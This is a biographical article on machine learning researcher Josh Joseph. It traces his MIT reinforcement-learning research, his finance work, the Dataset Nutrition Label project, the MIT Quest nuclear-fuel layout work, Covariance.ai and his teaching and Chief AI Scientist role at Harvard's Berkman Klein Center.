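# Josh Joseph: from machine learning research at MIT to Chief AI Scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

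## Training and robotics research at MIT, 2006 to 2014

Joshua (Josh) Joseph is a machine learning researcher and the Chief AI Scientist of the Berkman Klein Center (BKC), Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society. He came to machine learning through engineering, and as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) he worked on robots that must act in surroundings too complicated to describe exactly.

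According to his Harvard Law School faculty biography, *Joshua Joseph*, he earned bachelor's degrees in applied mathematics and mechanical engineering from the Rochester Institute of Technology in 2006, then a master's (2008) and a Ph.D. (2014) from MIT. The biography is the only source for the Rochester degrees. For the MIT degrees, there is also first-hand evidence in his two theses, which MIT's library holds. Both are from the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, with Nicholas Roy as an adviser.

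### Reinforcement learning and its vocabulary

Much of Joseph's graduate work was in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. For example, a robot might learn to balance a pole on a cart. The state at each moment is the cart's position, the pole's angle, and how fast both are moving. When the robot takes an action, such as pushing the cart left, the state changes and the robot receives a reward, perhaps one point for every instant the pole stays near upright.

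A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. A dynamics model is a learned description of how the world changes when the robot acts. Formally, it gives the probability m(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The return of a policy π is the total reward it earns on average over a run of T steps,

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_T−1)],

and the aim is to find the policy with the highest return.

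Joseph's doctoral research concerned model-based learning, in which researchers fit a dynamics model to recorded data and then use the model to work out which policy would do best for a robot. A robot can also search for a good policy by trial and error alone, but that takes many trials, which are slow and sometimes dangerous on real hardware. Joseph worked on a hard version of model-based learning called the batch setting, where the recorded data are fixed and the robot cannot collect more.

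### Learning how Boston taxis move

A collision between two driverless cars motivated Joseph's master's thesis, *Nonparametric Bayesian Behavior Modeling* (2008). It happened in November 2007 at the Urban Challenge, a race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the cars had to obey traffic laws. Cornell's car stopped in the road and MIT's car went round it. As MIT's car pulled back into the lane, Cornell's car moved off and the two bumped. Joseph argued that they might have avoided this if either had been able to model the other's behaviour. His second supervisor was Adam Rzepniewski of the Draper Laboratory, which supported the work.

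He set out to predict a driver's next turn and final destination from the first part of a route. Nobody knows beforehand how many habitual routes a city contains, so he wanted a model that would infer the number from data and also reserve some probability for routes absent from the data. In a simulated city of 840 road segments, the model predicted the next turn correctly more than 80% of the time with 30% of a path observed.

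Real traffic was harder to model. Joseph extracted 22,724 paths from 18 million GPS readings that MIT's CarTel project had collected from Boston taxis, and the model grouped the paths around 12 destinations, including the airport. Given the first third of a test path, it predicted the right destination 77.4% of the time, but only once Joseph had removed every path that did not match an earlier one. With those paths included, it would have predicted the most popular destination for every taxi. For nine of the 12 destinations, it also underestimated how often taxis would take unfamiliar routes (54% predicted against 70% in the test data for the airport). Joseph called the taxi results "promising but inconclusive".

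Part of the problem was that the thesis model stored a route as a list of waypoints, so a stray GPS reading could make a familiar route look like a new one. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach to Modeling Mobility Patterns* (Joseph, Doshi-Velez and Roy, 2010) instead describes a pattern of movement as a velocity field over the map, which gives the approximate direction and speed of cars following that pattern at each point. Each pattern is a pair of Gaussian processes, one for east–west velocity and one for north–south. A Gaussian process fits a smooth surface to scattered, noisy measurements and estimates how uncertain the surface is between them. It works with irregular readings and doesn't need a grid.

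A second piece of mathematics, the Dirichlet process, settles how many patterns there are. Suppose a new trajectory arrives and brings the total to N. Before anyone looks at its shape, the probability that it belongs to existing pattern j is

n_j / (N − 1 + α),

where n_j is the number of earlier trajectories in that pattern, and the probability that it starts a new pattern is

α / (N − 1 + α).

The number α controls how readily new patterns appear, and the model infers it from the data. If α = 1 and there are ten earlier trajectories, six in pattern A and four in pattern B, the denominator is 11 − 1 + 1 = 11. The next trajectory then has a 6/11 chance of joining A, a 4/11 chance of joining B and a 1/11 chance of starting a new pattern. After a hundred more trajectories, the chance of a new pattern falls to 1/111. Patterns with more trajectories are therefore more likely to gain the next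 one, and new patterns keep appearing, but less often.

The model multiplies each of these starting odds by how well that pattern's velocity field accounts for the new trajectory. If B accounts for it ten times as well as A, the odds change from 6:4 in favor of A to 40:6 in favor of B. The software also revisits earlier assignments by taking out one trajectory at a time, treating it as the latest arrival and drawing its pattern again.

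Joseph and colleagues built a simulated chase to test whether better predictions lead to better actions. A helicopter flies over a 20-by-20 grid covering about ten square miles of Boston and tries to stay above a taxi. It loses no points for staying still, one for moving one cell and two for moving two, and it gains ten for each step it spends in the taxi's cell. The taxis followed 500 real CarTel trajectories, which the researchers fed in one by one so that the model learned as it went. They mainly compared their model with a naive pursuer that flew to wherever the taxi was and with several Markov models, which predict a car's next grid cell from its present position and velocity and ignore where it came from.

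The new model collected the most reward overall, gaining its advantage early, when data were scarce. The Markov models at first did worse than naive pursuit because they had to learn a separate set of numbers for every cell. They eventually earned reward at a similar rate to the new model but never made up the early shortfall. The new model needed about ten times as much computation as a Markov model, though an update still took only minutes.

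A year later Joseph, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach to Modeling Motion Patterns*, made the chase harder by giving the helicopter several taxis to intercept and, after the start, letting it see only those within about 1.5 miles. When a taxi was out of sight, the model filled in the gaps by discarding every route that would have brought the taxi into view. Over 100 tasks their approach did much better from the outset, while the Markov model ended up no better than simple pursuit. In a synthetic test with six known patterns, the model correctly grouped about 74% of trajectory pairs that shared a pattern and separated about 84% of those that did not.

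The researchers had trained their model to explain the data, whereas the helicopter's task was to earn reward. This happened to work on the taxis, but they noted in a footnote in both papers that the model that explains data best is not necessarily the best one to plan with, a point that matters for the work that followed.

### Choosing a model by the reward it earns

*Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, a robotics conference paper by Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013), covers the case where it does not work, in which the models are wrong by construction. A model class is the set of candidate models a learner can choose from, such as every cart-pole with some cart mass, pole mass and pole length. It is misspecified when none of its members can match the true behaviour of the world. Engineers routinely accept this because they do not know the true physics or because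 a small model needs less data.

The usual way to choose a model from the class is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. With enough data, this method finds the true model if the class contains it. Otherwise, the result is a compromise across all the data, including situations a good policy would never enter. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line overall can be badly off in the one stretch the robot depends on, and collecting more points does not correct the error.

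Their remedy, Reward Based Model Search, keeps the small wrong model and changes the test for choosing it. The search runs as follows.

1. Start from some setting of the model's parameters and a step size.
2. Pick one parameter and form three candidate models: the current one, one with that parameter a step higher, and one with it a step lower.
3. Work out the best policy for each candidate, as if that candidate were true.
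4. Estimate from the recorded data how much reward each of the three policies would earn in the real world.
5. If a neighbour beats the current model, move to it and try again. If neither does, go on to the next parameter.
6. After the last parameter, halve the step size and go round again, until the step is very small.
7. Repeat everything from many random starting points and from the maximum likelihood model, and keep the best result.

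Step 4 is tricky because the recordings come from other policies. Joseph and colleagues used an existing technique called Model-Free Monte Carlo, which builds artificial runs from recorded transitions. Each run begins at the start state with the action the policy would take there. The method finds the recorded transition closest to that state and action, moves to the state where that transition led, and repeats, using each transition only once. The estimate is the average over ten such runs. The dynamics model is used only to generate policies, not to score them, so a model with an absurd pole mass is acceptable if the policy it yields keeps the pole up.

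A simulated test called mountain car shows the failure of maximum likelihood most clearly. A car must build up speed in a valley to climb the hill on the right, and it loses a point per step, up to 500. The researchers put a rock on the slope and added a second valley to the left with different physics. The two-parameter model could not represent either change. Maximum likelihood scored −500 at every setting, even when the rock had no effect, because data from the irrelevant second valley distorted the fit. With those data removed by hand, it succeeded only when the rock's effect was small. Reward Based Model Search got the car up the hill across a wide range of settings using all the data.

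In the simulated cart-pole the unmodelled effect was a downward wind. The highest possible score was 500, and each learner had 10,000 recorded episodes.

| Wind force | Maximum likelihood | Reward Based Model Search | Planner given the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 283 | 384 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

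With little or no wind, the method of choosing a model made little difference. At a wind of 0.2, maximum likelihood's score had fallen by more than half, and more data did not help. It scored 171 with both 50 and 20,000 episodes. A much larger model, a table with an entry for every cell of a fine grid, matched the planner that had the true model, but it needed about 50,000 episodes. Reward Based Model Search scored 364 with 500 episodes, but it may never match that planner because no model in its small class is correct.

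The physical experiment used a water channel belonging to another MIT robotics group. A thin plate, 20 cm tall, stood in flowing water on a hinge at its trailing edge, and a motor slid the hinge from side to side. The task was to keep the plate pointing into the current, which tended to swing it round like a weather vane. Nobody can write down the dynamics of that flow exactly. The researchers gave their method the textbook model of a cart and pole in air, which has three parameters, and 316 recorded episodes, about 45 minutes of data. The episodes came from hand-made controllers that never held the plate in position for more than a few seconds.

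The controller produced by Reward Based Model Search held the plate for the full 10 seconds in all 10 trials. Maximum likelihood with the same three-parameter model averaged 0.8 seconds, and the large table averaged 1.1. The new method also improved with more training, from 2.3 seconds with 50 episodes to 6.3 with 150, while the other two methods did not improve. These results come from one apparatus and ten runs of the final controller, and because every trial stopped at 10 seconds, they don't show how long the plate would have stayed up.

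The theoretical guarantees are weaker than the experiments might suggest. The search is certain to find the best model in its class only with infinitely dense data and unlimited computation. With limited data and computation, a search that starts from the maximum likelihood model is guaranteed only to do no worse than that model on average over the data sets one might have collected, so it can still do worse on a particular data set. This guarantee also assumes that the search moves only when the estimated gain exceeds a margin for error, which the published algorithm does not include. Joseph and colleagues left deriving a bound that holds with high probability to future work, and *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Joseph, Velez and Roy, 2014) supplied one for the stitched estimates.

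Joseph and colleagues credit a 2001 article by Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett with the same warning about badly chosen model classes. Their own method solves for a new policy each time it adjusts a parameter, which is feasible with three parameters but hard to imagine with the millions in a neural network. Nathan Lambert and colleagues gave the problem its present name in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) counted 46 papers proposing solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The problem remains unsolved for today's world models, which are large dynamics models that learn from images. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trained such models further in 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but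 the choice of plans improved significantly in only 7. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring these models on image quality repeats the mismatch.

### The 2014 thesis

Joseph's doctoral thesis, *Decision making in the presence of complex dynamics from limited, batch data* (2014), treats the taxi work and the water-channel work as answers to the same problem. When a robot in a complicated world has only a small, fixed set of data, a model rich enough to be right needs more data than anyone can collect, and a model simple enough to fit with the available data is wrong. The thesis proposes two solutions. One is to accept a wrong model and select it by estimated performance, as in Reward Based Model Search. The other is to let the model class grow as data come in, with the kind of Bayesian nonparametric statistics Joseph had used in the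 taxi work.

The last part of the thesis combines them, by growing the set of policies and judging policies by reward. It corresponds to the paper with Javier Velez and Roy, which starts from a weakness of the 2013 approach. A learner that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated reward does poorly when data are scarce, because among many policies some will look good by luck. The cure comes from statistical learning theory, where it goes by the name of structural risk minimisation. The designer arranges the policies beforehand in nested classes, from small to large, and the learner maximises a cautious lower bound on the return in place of the estimate itself:

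V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − d − 2(B − A)√(ln(1/δ) / 2N) − Ω.

V̂ is the estimate from stitched runs, and d accounts for error from the stitching, so it is large when recorded transitions lie far apart. The square-root term accounts for chance variation in N episodes whose returns lie between A and B. Ω is a penalty for the size of the policy class and depends on how well its policies could fit pure noise. The bound holds with probability 1 − 3δ for any small δ the designer chooses. With little data, the penalty dominates and the learner stays with a small class, but it can use a larger one as data accumulate.

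Joseph and colleagues tested this method in three simulations: a one-dimensional toy problem, an inverted pendulum and a camera that follows an intruder. In each, the method beat the plain reward-maximiser when data were scarce. Only the toy problem shows the class growing gradually, through five sizes. The pendulum and the camera had two sizes each, and the smaller contained only the policy of doing nothing.

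## Finance, consulting and the Dataset Nutrition Label, 2014 to 2018

After his doctorate, Joseph built AI systems in industry, in finance and life sciences, according to *Josh Joseph*, his staff biography at the Berkman Klein Center (BKC). The fullest account of those years is an older biography on the website of Assembly, a fellowship programme that BKC and the MIT Media Lab began in 2017 to put technologists and policy people into project teams. Joseph was a fellow in 2018.

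### Trading, hedge funds and consulting

Most of Joseph's machine learning work up to 2018 was in finance. He co-founded a fully automated proprietary trading company, which used software to trade its own money. He also worked as a machine learning consultant and as Chief Science Officer of a company called Alpha Features. The Assembly biography doesn't name the trading company or give dates for these jobs, so their order is unclear. It credits him with over a decade of machine learning experience, which must include his student years, since he had finished his Ph.D. only four years earlier.

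A second source, the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, introduces Joseph as the CSO of Alpha Features, so he probably held the post around the start of 2018. Startupfest's *Robert Passarella*, an undated speaker page for the company's chief executive, describes Alpha Features as an early-stage business "organizing access to unstructured data". Unstructured data, such as news articles, isn't arranged in rows and columns, and a trading model can't use it until someone converts it into numbers.

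Joseph also carried out technical due diligence on more than a hundred hedge funds that used AI or machine learning. His client was an asset allocator, an organisation that divides money among outside funds. This work may have been connected with Alpha Features, because Robert Passarella was evaluating AI investment managers for that company, according to his O'Reilly speaker page for a September 2018 conference. But Joseph's biography doesn't name the allocator or make the connection.

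A central difficulty in judging such a fund is telling skill from luck. If a fund tries thousands of trading rules on the same price history, some will look profitable by chance. Joseph had dealt with a closely related problem in his thesis, when choosing among policies with little data. According to the biography, he had experience in finding and validating trading strategies, but it does not describe his methods or how well the trading company did.

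The biography also lists five projects outside finance that he worked on "as a consultant and during his time as a graduate student", but does not separate the two periods. Two of them, predicting taxi routes and controlling a robot in turbulent water, are clearly his MIT research. A third was a system that automatically identified cells for a life sciences company. The other two were pricing co-working offices and modelling how the batteries in iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners degrade, and either could date from his student years.

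### Three rounds of Assembly

The 2018 round of Assembly, on AI and its governance, began on 22 January with 21 participants, including Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director. They spent two weeks on design and forming teams, and the final twelve weeks building projects together. They also took a course on the ethics of AI with Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of BKC.

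Joseph's affiliation that spring differs between documents. BKC's announcement lists Alpha Features, the Assembly site lists "Researcher at the MIT Media Lab", and the paper his team released in May lists 33x.ai without explaining the name. Only the Assembly site mentions a Media Lab post, and it doesn't describe his research there.

Joseph was an Assembly fellow twice, in 2018 and 2021, although the Berkman Klein Center mentioned only the 2021 programme when it announced his appointment as Chief AI Scientist in July 2025. According to the Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021), the 2021 round consisted mainly of former fellows returning to continue their projects, and Joseph came back with the team he had joined in 2018.

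Between the two fellowships, Joseph was an adviser to Assembly. Its 2019 page lists him on the advisory board, with the MIT Quest for Intelligence as his affiliation. Its 2018 page lists him as both a fellow and an adviser, but the board on that page has the same 13 names as the 2019 board and also places Joseph at the Quest. Someone most likely copied the later board onto the older page, so his advisory role is reasonably certain only for 2019.

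### The team and the problem it chose

Joseph's 2018 team founded the Data Nutrition Project, which develops the Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary of what a dataset contains for developers to read before they train a model on the data. In May 2018, the team set out the idea in a draft paper, *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018). Joseph wrote it with Sarah Holland, who worked on public policy at Google; Ahmed Hosny, a data scientist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute; Sarah Newman, an artist and researcher at Harvard's metaLAB; and Kasia Chmielinski, a technologist at the US Digital Service.

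Joseph is the fourth of five authors. The paper marks Holland, Hosny and Chmielinski as equal contributors, which suggests that he and Newman had smaller parts. The Data Nutrition Project's website lists his role as "AI Research". Neither the paper nor the website confirms that he worked on the label's probabilistic module, the part closest to his graduate research.

The problem they chose comes from how supervised learning works. A developer collects past cases with known answers and trains a model on them to predict the answers for new cases. If a lender's past decisions were biased, a model trained on them will tend to repeat the bias. Gaps in the data can also cause bias, and the paper cites facial recognition systems that showed bias by skin shade because their training data was unrepresentative. Developers often find such faults only after they have released the model. They then have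 to return to the data, and the model may already have harmed someone.

Holland and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey to find out how often people analyse their data before developing a model. About 47% of respondents did some analysis, but 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it, and 59% relied mainly on experience and self-directed learning, such as online tutorials. The researchers acknowledged that the survey had limited reach and overrepresented Americans and Europeans in the private sector. They also took it as evidence of widespread interest in better practice, although these figures only describe what people already did.

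They modeled their solution on the Nutrition Facts panel on American food. Congress passed the law requiring the panel in 1990, and in surveys the paper cites, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at it when deciding what to buy or eat. About a third had stopped buying some food because of what they read. Food is an imperfect precedent because no law required labels on datasets. A closer precedent is the "Privacy Nutrition Label" that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft designed for websites' privacy policies. People who tried it found information faster and more accurately than with other formats, though this doesn't show that companies would adopt such labels voluntarily.

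*Datasheets for Datasets*, a rival proposal, called for a dataset's creators to document its origin, characteristics and suggested uses. Holland and colleagues saw their label as complementary. Anyone could make a label, and it would add statistics and interactive charts to the written description.

### The seven modules

The label consists of separate modules. Only the first is compulsory, and the label's author chooses others to suit the dataset. The team made a prototype using Dollars for Docs, a database that the newsroom ProPublica had compiled from US government records of payments by drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The team wanted data about people, from an organisation it could contact with questions.

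| Module | What it displays | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, dates and share of missing cells | 500 rows, 18 columns, 5.2% of cells missing |
| Provenance | Where the data came from, whom to contact and the version history | A federal health agency as the source, ProPublica as the author |
| Variables | A written description of each column | For example, the state where the recipient works |
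| Statistics | Ranges, averages, commonest and rarest values, and gaps | One drug, Xarelto, in 200 of the 500 rows |
| Pair Plots | Charts of any two columns the reader selects | Payments by state, with California and New York standing out |
| Probabilistic Model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | Estimated payments for a rarely listed drug in each state |
| Ground Truth Correlations | Links between the dataset and a trusted outside source | Payments against 2010 census figures on race |

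Even the simple modules could help a developer avoid a mistake. The median payment in the sample was $14, but a few large payments raised the mean to about $134. Because of Xarelto's 40% share, a model trained on these rows would have far more examples of that drug than of the others. The rows were only a subset of the database, though, so the imbalance might come from the sample.

The pair plot module requires more interpretation by the reader. California and New York have high spending partly because many people live there, and Holland and colleagues expected a specialist to adjust for population before drawing conclusions.

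The Probabilistic Model module handles rare entries with BayesDB, MIT software that infers a statistical model of a whole table and then generates artificial rows from it. The prototype used it to estimate where an under-represented drug would attract payments. Such estimates can help when there are few real rows, but only if the inferred model is roughly right. "The Dataset Nutrition Label" rates this module as highly subjective, since someone has to decide what to look for in the data.

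The most ambitious module looks for proxies. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another, as a zip code often does about race in the United States. A developer who deletes the race column may therefore still end up with a model that treats racial groups differently. To find such links, the module adds up the payments in each zip code, looks up the area's population in the census and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two sets of figures:

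r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

Here xᵢ could be the payments in zip code i and yᵢ the white share of its residents, while x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all zip codes. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive when places with more white residents tend to receive more money and near zero when there is no straight-line relationship. In the prototype, payments had a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative correlation with rural ones. Spending per person showed similar trends, so differences in population don't seem to account for the whole pattern.

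A correlation like this doesn't explain why the money went where it did. It was meant to prompt further investigation. It can also miss a proxy that involves several columns at once or a nonlinear relationship.

### Limits of the first label

Holland and colleagues considered only tabular datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows. They did not know whether the format would work for other types of data, or how often an expert would have to help. For example, software might not recognise a column of zip codes under the heading "geographic area". A label could also fail to prompt the right questions and leave biased data undetected, particularly because complex models pick up proxies that nobody has thought to look for.

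They were also wary of the phrase "ground truth". The module treats the outside dataset as accurate and objective, so the comparison can do harm if that benchmark is faulty. For example, a census that undercounts a group would distort every correlation involving that group. They proposed making labels for the benchmark datasets as well, with space for readers to comment. This would help people notice known faults, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to judge the benchmark. The food label has a similar weakness, as consumers told researchers that they found its "Daily Value" benchmark confusing.

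The label also raises a privacy problem. The authors hoped that a label might one day stand in for a secret dataset, so that an outsider could audit the data without seeing it. But by their own ratings, the three modules best suited to finding hidden relationships (Pair Plots, Probabilistic Model and Ground Truth Correlations) also expose the most data, and an adversary could in theory use the distributions on a label to approximate the original dataset. A company that published only the safe modules would give an auditor little more than a description of the data.

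The team predicted in the paper that labels would lead to better models, but they had not tested this. The prototype showed that they could build the modules and display them together. Later work would have to test whether developers with a label choose better data than developers without one.

### Later versions and Joseph's departure

The team then asked data scientists and dataset owners what they thought. Many wanted to address problems in their data but lacked the time, expertise or tools. They also tended to have a particular use in mind, and no fixed label could suit every use of a dataset. The second version therefore starts from the intended use. The reader selects a use and a type of prediction, and the label displays the relevant warnings, with colours to indicate whether a known remedy exists. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022),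 written in 2020, describes this version and again lists Joseph as fourth author, this time of seven.

In the redesign, written information largely replaced the statistical modules that had distinguished the first label, and many of the questions came from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The team planned to bring the statistics back later. It was working on labels for state-level COVID-19 figures, New York eviction and housing complaints, and images of melanoma, a skin cancer. Chmielinski and colleagues also raised new difficulties, including how to keep a label current when the data keeps changing. They warned that a future version might let someone "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults.

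A third version, released in 2022, covers a dataset's intended and known uses, how its owners cleaned it and now manage it, any ethical or technical reviews, which subpopulations it includes, and its risks. Consumer Reports, which gave Chmielinski a fellowship in 2022 to develop the label, mentions healthcare and humanitarian uses. The Data Nutrition Project is now a nonprofit that also sells consulting and will make certified labels for companies' private data.

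There is little evidence of the project's recent activity. The latest publications on its website are from 2024, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Data Nutrition Project* (2022), a directory entry last edited in April 2025, lists the project as active. Neither source shows whether it was still developing the label in 2026.

Joseph no longer appears to be involved in the Data Nutrition Project. He was on the team for the 2021 fellowship, but a version of the project's website with entries up to 2023 lists him among its alumni, as does a later version.

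## From MIT's Quest for Intelligence to Harvard, 2018 to 2025

Joseph went back to MIT to work at the Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide initiative the university launched in 2018 to find out how brains produce intelligence and how engineers can reproduce it. His Harvard biographies give his title there as Chief Intelligence Architect but don't describe the job. MIT's pages from 2020 partly describe it.

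### Machine learning for other people's problems

In its early years, the MIT Quest for Intelligence had a Core for basic research and a Bridge for building useful tools. Joseph's work, as described on MIT's pages, was mostly building tools. He and his team helped researchers in other fields apply machine learning to their data. Daniel reported in *AI Takes Research to the Next Level*, written for an MIT magazine, that the Quest was supporting close to 100 research teams by spring 2020.

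Joseph told Daniel that a project usually contained some function that nobody knew how to write as code, so his team used machine learning to work out what it should be. The team also learned from the projects whether techniques from the research literature worked amid "all the grit and nuance and noise" of real problems.

One project came from Joseph's old department, Aeronautics and Astronautics. A researcher named Kopp had X-rayed aircraft and spacecraft composites under stress and was searching the images for cracks by eye, which took about 15 hours a scan. The unknown function here takes an image and marks the damage. Kopp's group supplied 70,000 images that people had already classified, and a model trained on them found damage in scans ten times the size of the training scans, saving hundreds of hours. But Kopp said that repeated manual analyses of the same material turned up different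 weak points, and a model can learn such inconsistencies from its labels.

From March 2020 the Quest's engineers also built part of a system that modelled how COVID-19 might spread on campus, using anonymised data such as health declarations and door-card records. MIT's reports on that work don't mention Joseph, so it is unclear whether he took part.

### Nuclear fuel as a game

In his best-documented project of these years, Joseph returned to reinforcement learning, applying it to the layout of fuel rods in nuclear reactors. The rods stand in grids called assemblies. Uranium drives the reaction, and some rods also contain gadolinium, which slows it. Balancing the two reduces fuel use and maintenance, but there are far too many possible layouts to try them all.

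Isaac Wolverton, an undergraduate, spent a year on the problem with Joseph and the MIT nuclear engineer Koroush Shirvan, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Undergraduates develop next generation intelligence tools*. Wolverton first trained an agent (in reinforcement learning, the program that learns to act) on a simpler puzzle, arranging coloured tiles so that as few as possible touched another of the same colour. The agent kept finding the best strategy as he increased the puzzle from four tiles to 225 and from two colours to five.

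He then moved to a simulated core of 36 rods with two levels of uranium enrichment and 2.1 million possible layouts. Two choices for each of 36 rods would give about 69 billion layouts, so the simulation probably required symmetry about a diagonal, which leaves 21 free positions in a 6-by-6 grid and 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, layouts. The agent found the best one. A computer can check 2.1 million layouts one at a time, but a full-size assembly has 100 rods and the lab wanted 19 enrichment levels, which would give 19⁵⁵, or more than 10⁷⁰, layouts even with the same symmetry. In May 2020 Wolverton said there was no breakthrough yet.

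Martineau (2020) reported in *Want cheaper nuclear energy?* that by December the system had produced dozens of layouts that the researchers estimated would make each rod last about 5% longer and save a typical plant $3 million a year. The agent earned points for moves that followed rules taken from engineers' experience, such as putting low-uranium rods at the edges, spreading out the gadolinium rods, or keeping their number between 16 and 18.

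The reactor agent could keep practising in simulation for as long as computing time allowed, whereas the robots in Joseph's thesis had only a fixed set of data. The researchers built their expert knowledge into the reward, and the lead author, Majdi Radaideh, said the rules kept the neural networks from "wasting time on random processes". Joseph called the study an exciting example of moving a technique from board and video games to practical problems.

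Joseph is the third of eight authors on the resulting journal article, *Physics-informed reinforcement learning optimization of nuclear assembly design* (Radaideh, Wolverton and colleagues, 2021). His co-authors include his former adviser Nicholas Roy and two employees of Exelon, which then owned 21 reactors. At the end of 2020, Exelon was testing an early version of the system in a virtual environment, and a spokesperson said the company could be ready to use it in a year or two. The savings were therefore forecasts, and nobody had yet measured them at a plant.

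### His title and dates at the Quest

MIT's pages gave Joseph three titles in 2020: "AI engineer" in May, "research scientist" in December, and chief intelligence architect only in Daniel's article. That article confirms the last title first-hand and shows that he had a team, but it doesn't define the role. Roy became the Quest's engineering lead in January 2020, so Joseph probably worked under him again.

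The dates of his time at the Quest are approximate. He seems to have started before July 2019, since Assembly's 2019 page already listed the Quest as his affiliation and MIT Quest for Intelligence's *MIT Reports to the President 2019–2020* (2020) doesn't name him among the new staff. He had probably left the staff by mid-2022. The staff list in MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President 2021–2022* (2022) doesn't include him, and it names Katherine Fairchild as the newly promoted leader of the engineering team. He is also missing from the list in MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President 2022–2023* (2023).

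In 2021 the Quest began to focus on a few long-term research "Missions", such as studying how children learn from very few examples, and its engineers increasingly built software for them. Joseph is still connected with the Quest as a visiting scientist, according to MIT Corporate Relations' directory page *Joshua M Joseph*. The initiative is now called the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence, after a donor.

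### Covariance.ai

Covariance.ai started in 2020, while Joseph was still at the Quest working on the reactor project, although his biographies place its founding after his time there.

Covariance estimates a company's sales and other financial figures from outside data. Its chief executive, Michael Fleder, described the problem in a video, MIT Startup Exchange's *Covariance.ai* (2023). A restaurant chain such as Chipotle reports its sales once a quarter, after a delay, but investors and competitors want to know what it sold yesterday. They can buy plenty of indirect data, but it is noisy and biased, and the true figures arrive too rarely to correct it easily. Fleder therefore calls this a small-data problem, even when the datasets are large.

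Suppose, for example, that card records capture $1 million of spending at a chain over a quarter, and the chain later reports sales of $50 million. The records cover one dollar in 50, so $12,000 of recorded spending in a day gives an estimate of about $600,000 in sales. But that share changes as cardholders come and go, and the cardholders may not resemble the chain's other customers. A single quarterly total also isn't enough to tell which daily estimates were wrong.

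Covariance uses machine learning to combine many such sources, building on theory from Fleder's doctoral work with Devavrat Shah at MIT. Fleder said the research had beaten one of Wall Street's hardest forecasting benchmarks, which he didn't name.

The business suits Joseph's background in automated trading and his thesis on making decisions from limited data, but there is little public evidence of what he does there. A company profile by de Wolff, in *Covariance.ai*, names Fleder and the company's president, Matt Perlein, as founders. Neither the profile nor the video mentions Joseph. His title of Chief Science Officer comes from Harvard's pages about him. The news site AlleyWatch gives some outside support for his being a co-founder. Its funding notice of 9 March 2026, reproduced in *Covariance Ai* on the job site Simplify, names Joseph, Perlein and Fleder as the founders and reports that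 Covariance raised $11 million from six investors.

Harvard's pages credit the company with two distinctions. One is its selection for STEX25, an MIT Startup Exchange accelerator that connects MIT-linked startups with large companies. At launch, the programme was to choose 25 startups from more than 1,000 in the Exchange's database, according to MIT News' *ILP and STEX launch STEX25*. It gives them no money and takes no stake in them, according to Xconomy's *MIT Accelerator STEX25 Launches With Five Boston-Area Startups*. Covariance was a member from 20 January 2023 to 31 December 2024. Selection brought introductions to possible customers, and it is better evidence of the company's commercial promise than of the quality of its forecasts.

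The other is the 2024 Cubies Innovation Prize from Harvard's D^3 Institute. Only the Harvard pages about Joseph mention the prize, and they don't explain what it was for.

### Teaching at Harvard Law School

Joseph was teaching at Harvard before the Berkman Klein Center hired him. In spring 2025 he taught a course called "Agentic AI and the Law" with Jonathan Zittrain, the Center's co-founder, and Jordi Weinstock. It covered AI agents in the newer sense of the term, usually systems built on a large language model that take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.

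On the first day, the teachers had OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, order cookies for everyone in the class. Joseph (2026) recalled in a piece for the Center that it "went okay", though he had to step in a few times, especially when Operator tried to have the cookies delivered to Portugal. This was a good problem to show to lawyers because an agent can spend a user's money on a mistake, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer.

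By January 2026 he found the demonstration "a bit boring" because agents had improved so much. He was thinking of replacing the cookie order with an agent that would take the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on its own. He was also preparing to teach another course with Zittrain and Weinstock, "Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance: The AI Triad", about the competing values and incentives behind arguments over AI. Joseph presented it as part of the Center's effort to help different AI communities understand one another. Harvard Law School lists him as a Lecturer on Law for spring 2027 as well.

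### The post of Chief AI Scientist

In July 2025 the Berkman Klein Center announced that Joseph had joined as its first Chief AI Scientist. No dated document shows him in the job earlier. A job board listed the vacancy on 11 July, so either Harvard had first advertised it some time before or the hiring was very quick.

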